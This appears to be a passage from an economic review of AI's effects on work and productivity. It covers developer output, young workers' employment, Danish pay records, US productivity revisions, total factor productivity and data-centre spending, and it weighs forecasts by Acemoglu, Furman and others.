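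Faster work can also make more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing their code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Reviewing had become a bottleneck, and a company that counted only finished code would have missed the extra reviewing, bugs and incidents.

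Relying on AI may also stop people from learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without, and then tested them. Those with AI averaged 50% on the test and the others 67%, according to Imas, and the AI group had finished only about two minutes sooner. A firm could therefore get its code slightly sooner but have less capable engineers later. However, engineers who asked the AI for explanations learned far more than those who let it do everything.

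Management also affects how much a firm gains from AI. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that a firm's structure and incentives each reduce the benefit it gets from its AI specialists, and that the two effects multiply. If each alone would leave the firm with 70% of the potential benefit, together they leave it with 49%. This is a proposed model, and they haven't measured the effects, but there is some evidence for the general idea. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with larger gains at firms that spent more on training. Their result also shows that AI can raise the productivity of whole firms, although much of their data predates ChatGPT.

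### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has the best records for checking whether AI has changed pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official data on earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect early, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers.

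Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. Because they compared changes, any pay gap that already existed between the two groups was not counted as an effect of AI. The estimated effects on both pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits from them.

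An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), nevertheless put the average time saving from chatbots at 3%. If employers had passed half of that on in higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, an increase too small for the newer estimates to rule out. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. However, people who change jobs for better pay may be unusually ambitious, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

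The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents could do much office work. The method also can't detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If AI made journalism cheaper and lowered every journalist's pay by 5%, comparing the two groups would show no effect.

### Are young people losing out?

The strongest sign of lost jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 15% relative to less exposed occupations, according to Imas. Employment of experienced workers held fairly steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

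The 15% decline is relative to less exposed jobs, and the actual loss could be much smaller. If employment of young people grew by 10% in less exposed jobs and fell by 6.5% in the most exposed ones, the relative decline would be 15%.

Morgan Frank and colleagues object that the job market in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise in early 2022. In LinkedIn data, people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered these occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates. Something other than ChatGPT must therefore have started the decline. The usual explanations are higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom after the pandemic.

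Replying in February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. When they compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, the link between AI exposure and falling employment became statistically significant only in 2024. Imas thinks both teams are largely right, because AI was too weak to replace anyone in 2022 but may have started to do so around 2024. That fits the timing, although a decline already under way for other reasons could also have continued into 2024.

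A better test is whether the losses occurred at firms that adopted AI, and the evidence on this conflicts. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but firms that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut their young staff any more than other firms. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied the records of 62 million workers and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Such firms are probably more committed to AI than Danish firms that encourage their staff to use chatbots. They may also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI.

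So AI has probably reduced hiring of young people at some American firms, but no one has shown that it caused the whole 15%.

### Layoffs and the wider job market

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are more direct evidence of its effect only if AI caused them. Executives may blame AI for cuts that result from their own mistakes, a practice critics call "AI-washing", according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Layoff figures also don't capture reduced hiring, such as when a firm stops taking on juniors, and executives expect reduced hiring to account for most of AI's effect on jobs.

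In the same article, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution said she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give to students and recent graduates. If many employers reach the same conclusion, young people will find fewer openings even if no one is laid off. In April 2026, however, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, though more had begun to think it soon could. The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks American employment, had also found mostly stability, according to Imas.

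The kinds of work people do can change even when the total number of jobs doesn't. The finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected the share of their staff in routine clerical jobs to fall by about two percentage points by 2028, with skilled technical jobs making up part of the difference. A clerk who loses her job to AI may not be able to take one of the new technical jobs.

AI's effect should appear early in online freelancing, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that in online labour markets, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for AI-related work grew. Most employees do a wider range of tasks than freelancers, and AI can do only some of them reliably. Boston Consulting Group expects AI to reshape more than half of American jobs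 within two or three years but to replace far fewer, according to Oman Observer.

### Forecasts for firms and jobs

These studies support the sceptics who said that impressive results on single tasks would not quickly change whole firms. Most firms use AI, but nine in ten executives have noticed no effect, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion. The studies don't support the stronger view that AI is useless at work. The two results that people most often cite for that view are METR's finding of a slowdown, which is out of date, and the 95% failure rate, which was never sound.

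Acemoglu's main estimate implies that AI will raise labour productivity by about 1.2% over ten years, or 0.12 points a year. The 0.29% gain that Yotzov and colleagues found over three years is close to that, at about 0.1 points a year. But if the finance chiefs' implied gain of 0.6% for 2025 is correct, American firms got half of his ten-year total in a single year. If their forecast for 2026 is also correct, the total after two years will be 2.4%, twice what he expects in ten. The executives in these surveys expect more from AI than Acemoglu does, though some sceptics quote the surveys as proof that it does little.

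The most alarming predictions about jobs have not come true either. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. None of these studies found losses on that scale. But the five years don't end until 2030, and such losses would probably show up first as weaker hiring of people in their early twenties.

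## Do national statistics show an effect yet?

Nine in ten executives report that AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity, yet American productivity growth has picked up. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in business outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so this is more a recovery from a slow decade than a boom. Economists mostly accept these figures but disagree about how much of the improvement, if any, comes from AI.

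### How much a quarter's figure can change

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had first put the increase over the year at 2.1%. It revised its estimate for the quarter alone far more, from 3.6% to 4.9%. Quarterly figures are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, so they magnify any correction about fourfold. The bureau raised its estimate of the actual growth in output per hour during the quarter from about 0.9% to 1.2%, mainly because businesses had produced more than it first thought. Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI adds only about 0.12% to labour productivity in a whole year, so if he is right, the effect economists are looking for is less than half the size of this routine correction of 0.3 percentage points.

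The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figures for other recent quarters down. It cut the figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported. For the last quarter of 2025, it announced 2.8% in March, but by May Frey was citing an official figure of 1.8%. That drop of more than a third within two months weakens any case for an AI boom based on the March figure.

Hours worked are also uncertain, partly because of immigration. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) explains that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the total headcount they report to the bureau, but leave them out of unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians later use the insurance reports to correct the employment figures. If this correction removed an extra 0.5% of all hours in a single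 year, measured productivity growth would be half a percentage point too high. The Productivity Institute thinks the problem may have grown since 2024, but no one knows its size.

### What else raises output per hour

Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment, keep only their most experienced staff, or get enough customers to keep idle staff busy. Statisticians can estimate the first two effects and subtract them, which leaves growth in TFP:

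growth in labour productivity = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workforce composition + growth in TFP

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives this breakdown for the last two full years. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 |
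| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP growth almost halved in 2025, while more firms were adopting AI. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and grew 1.6% in 2023. The pandemic probably explains the swings in 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused the 2021 jump because it wasn't released until November 2022.

Total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about twice the 0.6% of the previous business cycle. AI may have contributed, but if it were the main cause, we would expect growth to have risen as more businesses adopted it. Instead, growth was fastest in 2023, when under 4% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, and slowest in 2025, when many more were.

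The bureau's TFP figures also don't adjust for utilisation, which is how intensively firms use the staff and equipment they already have. The San Francisco Fed, one of the regional banks of America's central bank, publishes a series that does, using estimates of changes in how hard people work and how many hours a week equipment runs. According to its *Total Factor Productivity*, TFP grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but the adjusted version fell by 0.42%. Higher utilisation therefore accounts for more than all of that year's TFP growth.

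No one can observe effort directly, so the adjustment is an estimate, and it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at a rate of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. That fall surely doesn't mean technology got worse. The August version of the series also ends before the strong third quarter of 2026.

Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses the San Francisco Fed's data to compare growth since early 2023 with growth from 2005 to 2022. This table shows that comparison alongside the bureau's.

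| Yearly growth | Recent period | Earlier period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.3% (since late 2019) | 1.5% (2007–2019) | 0.8 points |
| TFP, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.0% (2019–2025) | 0.6% (2007–2019) | 0.4 points |
| Labour productivity, Li | 2.5% (early 2023 to mid-2026) | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 1.0 points |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation, Li | 0.7% (since early 2023) | 0.5% (2005–2022) | 0.2 points |

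According to Li's figures, annual labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point, but total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only a fifth of that increase. Investment and more intensive use of workers and equipment have together added 1.3 points a year since early 2023, nearly twice as much as before. TFP grew by 2% a year during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

TFP excludes the contribution of capital, which can include part of AI's effect. If a law firm's lawyers get faster because the firm bought AI software, some of the improvement counts as capital's contribution. TFP is the right measure for checking Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year, because that forecast is for TFP, but it is too narrow to show how much richer AI is making the country.

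### Who sees AI in the figures

Brynjolfsson, who has bet on high productivity growth in the 2020s, is the best-known optimist. According to Ma, he said in February 2026 that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when earlier investment in reorganising firms starts to raise productivity. He pointed out that statisticians had cut their count of American jobs by about 403,000 while output stayed strong, so fewer people than first counted must have produced it.

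That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so removing 403,000 raises output per worker by only 0.25%. Output has also grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist. The bureau's later figure of 2.2% for 2025 is about 50% above the 2007–2019 average, not double it, and below the 2024 figure.

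A better way to look for AI's effect is to check whether productivity has grown most in the industries that use AI most. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics took this approach and noticed that information and communications companies produced more with fewer staff in the third quarter of 2025. Their earlier job cuts were probably a correction after too much hiring in the pandemic, but the cuts continued while business boomed. "All this implies that AI is making a large contribution to productivity growth," he wrote in a note that Ma (2026) quotes.

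FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports newer data from the same part of the economy. Output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. Growth in this sector is normally high, averaging 7.68% since 2010. The sector employs 1.8% of American workers, who on average produce about four times as much as other workers, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growth six percentage points above its average could therefore add up to 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

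However, the sector includes data centres, which need a lot of expensive equipment and hardly any staff. Each new one raises output per worker even if no employee works faster. So the 13.7% partly measures how much computing the country has installed to run AI, and is weak evidence of whether AI helps the customers who pay for it.

Li looked for those customers and mostly didn't find them. In Census Bureau surveys, businesses in professional services, information, finance and education use AI the most. Li compared how much each industry contributed to productivity growth in 2024–2025 and in 2006–2019. The contribution from professional services, which include law and consulting, rose more than that of other industries. But information, finance and education did not contribute more than before. The information sector's jump in the year to mid-2026 came largely after the period Li studied,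 so it may be new or may reflect a burst of data centre openings.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. He told reporters in July 2026 that AI had probably added about 0.5 percentage points in total to American productivity since 2019, according to Yicai's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). By his figures, labour productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% in all, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot, most have barely started, and others are less productive for now because they are paying people to experiment with AI and the experiments haven't produced results yet.

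In November, Furman (2026) wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that signs of an AI effect on productivity are visible "if you squint", but that they are debatable and not large. He expects labour productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, a large improvement but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

Carollo and colleagues, who are Federal Reserve staff, are usually counted among the doubters. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that most of the pickup began before generative AI. Furman could accept both conclusions, because half a point over several years is a small effect. Carollo and colleagues also think AI's effects will probably be large and persistent eventually. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

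Frey and Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, see no boom. Frey relies on the San Francisco Fed's adjusted series, which had grown by only 0.2% over the year when he wrote in May. He calls this labour productivity, but the series is adjusted TFP, which leaves out the gains from new equipment and so normally grows more slowly. The figure still supports his point that there was little sign of better technology at the time.

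Mihov told Yicai that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP and was no "AI miracle". That overstates the case, because the bureau's figures attribute half of the growth in 2024 and more than a third in 2025 to TFP. His claim about early 2026 is better supported. He calculated that TFP was falling then, and said the same workers with the same equipment were producing less. The San Francisco Fed's figures for the spring support this, but he was speaking before the third quarter, when output per hour grew faster than at any time since 2020.

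The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* reports that the bank's president, a self-described AI optimist, called the data "inconclusive" about a lasting rise in growth. The future is even more uncertain. In July 2026, more than 200 economists signed a statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Brynjolfsson helped to organise it and Acemoglu signed it. Acemoglu repeated his small forecast in June and has not abandoned it, but he evidently thinks a much larger effect is possible.

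### Building data centres raises GDP by itself

AI can also raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because GDP counts the construction of a data centre as output even if no one uses it. According to Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, AI increases demand because companies spend money on buildings, servers and research, and because people whose shares have gone up because of AI spend some of their gains.

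The spending is enormous. Furman puts it at about $840 billion a year for data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of GDP, which is more than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s reached. But most of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP covers only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, so GDP doesn't change. If it pays a local builder $100,000 to pour the foundations, GDP rises by the full amount. Furman assumes that about 90% of the computers and 80% of the communications equipment are imported, but only 10% of the construction, for an average import share of about 75%.

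Furman put these numbers into the Federal Reserve staff's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that was spent on imports, and GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. GDP was 0.6% higher when the rise in AI companies' share prices was included, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. These are total changes since mid-2024, not yearly ones.

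Estimates for 2025 range from about zero to 0.4 percentage points of growth, and different assumptions about imports could account for the whole range. If AI spending rises by 1% of GDP in a year and all of it goes to imports, it adds nothing to growth. If 75% goes to imports, the share Furman uses, it adds 0.25 points, and if 60% does, it adds 0.4. Furman thinks the share may be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller than 0.25 points.

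Economists also differ on which spending to count. Some include only computers, communications equipment and buildings, while others add software or power stations. Growth figures are adjusted for inflation, and Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other parts for data centres had become more expensive, so some of the extra spending bought no extra equipment. Estimates also depend on what economists assume would have happened without the boom. In Furman's simulation, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Simply adding up spending on data centres leaves out this effect.

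These choices explain why Furman also produced a much larger figure. He estimated that spending on data centres and related capital provided roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly. That calculation compares growth in one kind of spending with growth in GDP, without subtracting the imported part or accounting for what the money and workers would otherwise have done, so it doesn't mean the economy would have stopped growing without AI. Outside computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, perhaps partly because the AI boom has made borrowing more expensive for everyone else.

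Demand of this kind can disappear quickly. In the same model, if the building boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, far from a recession. But the model assumes a bust is a boom in reverse, which may understate the damage, since frightened lenders can make a bust much worse. The building boom is not evidence for or against Acemoglu's forecast, which is about what AI does for the people and firms that use it.

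### Comparing the data with Acemoglu's forecast

How Furman's 0.5 points compares with Acemoglu's forecast depends on when the gains arrived. Spread evenly from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, they come to about 0.08 points a year. If they all came after ChatGPT appeared, the rate is about 0.14, and if they all came in the last two years, it is 0.25. Acemoglu's 0.12 points a year is within this range, so his forecast is not obviously wrong so far, even by the estimate of Furman, who sees AI's effect in the figures and expects much more from it.

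Acemoglu's forecast looks less safe when gains are totaled. Furman's half a point would already be more than 40% of the gain Acemoglu expects over ten years. Part of that half point may come from older kinds of AI, which firms were using before the ten years began. But if use of AI keeps growing, later years should add more than the early ones, and the total would pass Acemoglu's ten-year figure well before 2034.

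Li's figures lead to a similar result. TFP has grown 0.2 percentage points a year faster since 2023 than before. If AI caused a third of that increase, Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 is almost exactly right, and if AI caused all of it, his estimate is too low by a factor of three. AI's contribution could exceed 0.2 points if something else, such as the cost of reorganising firms, has held TFP down.

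The San Francisco Fed used a model that looks for lasting shifts in past data to estimate whether a period of fast growth has begun. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability that labour productivity was in such a period, but only 21% for TFP. The results were also mixed when the model was given only the data up to 1997, when the computer boom was well under way, and labour productivity again looked stronger than TFP. Today's weak TFP figures are therefore equally compatible with a boom that has already started and with a false alarm. The model also can't identify the cause of fast growth, so even a very high probability would not show that AI was responsible.

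By a rough calculation, it could take about ten years to tell Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's. Suppose that TFP growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. An average over *n* years is then typically off by about 1/√*n* points, which is 0.58 after three years and 0.32 after ten. Aghion and Bunel's forecast is 0.61 points a year higher than Acemoglu's, about the size of the error after three years and twice the error after ten. The two forecasts therefore can't be told apart yet, but they might be by 2034. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario averages 2.1 points a year, so it should be detectable much sooner, but there was no sign of it in 2025, when total TFP growth was only 0.8%. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points is too small to distinguish from no effect, even with ten years of national figures.
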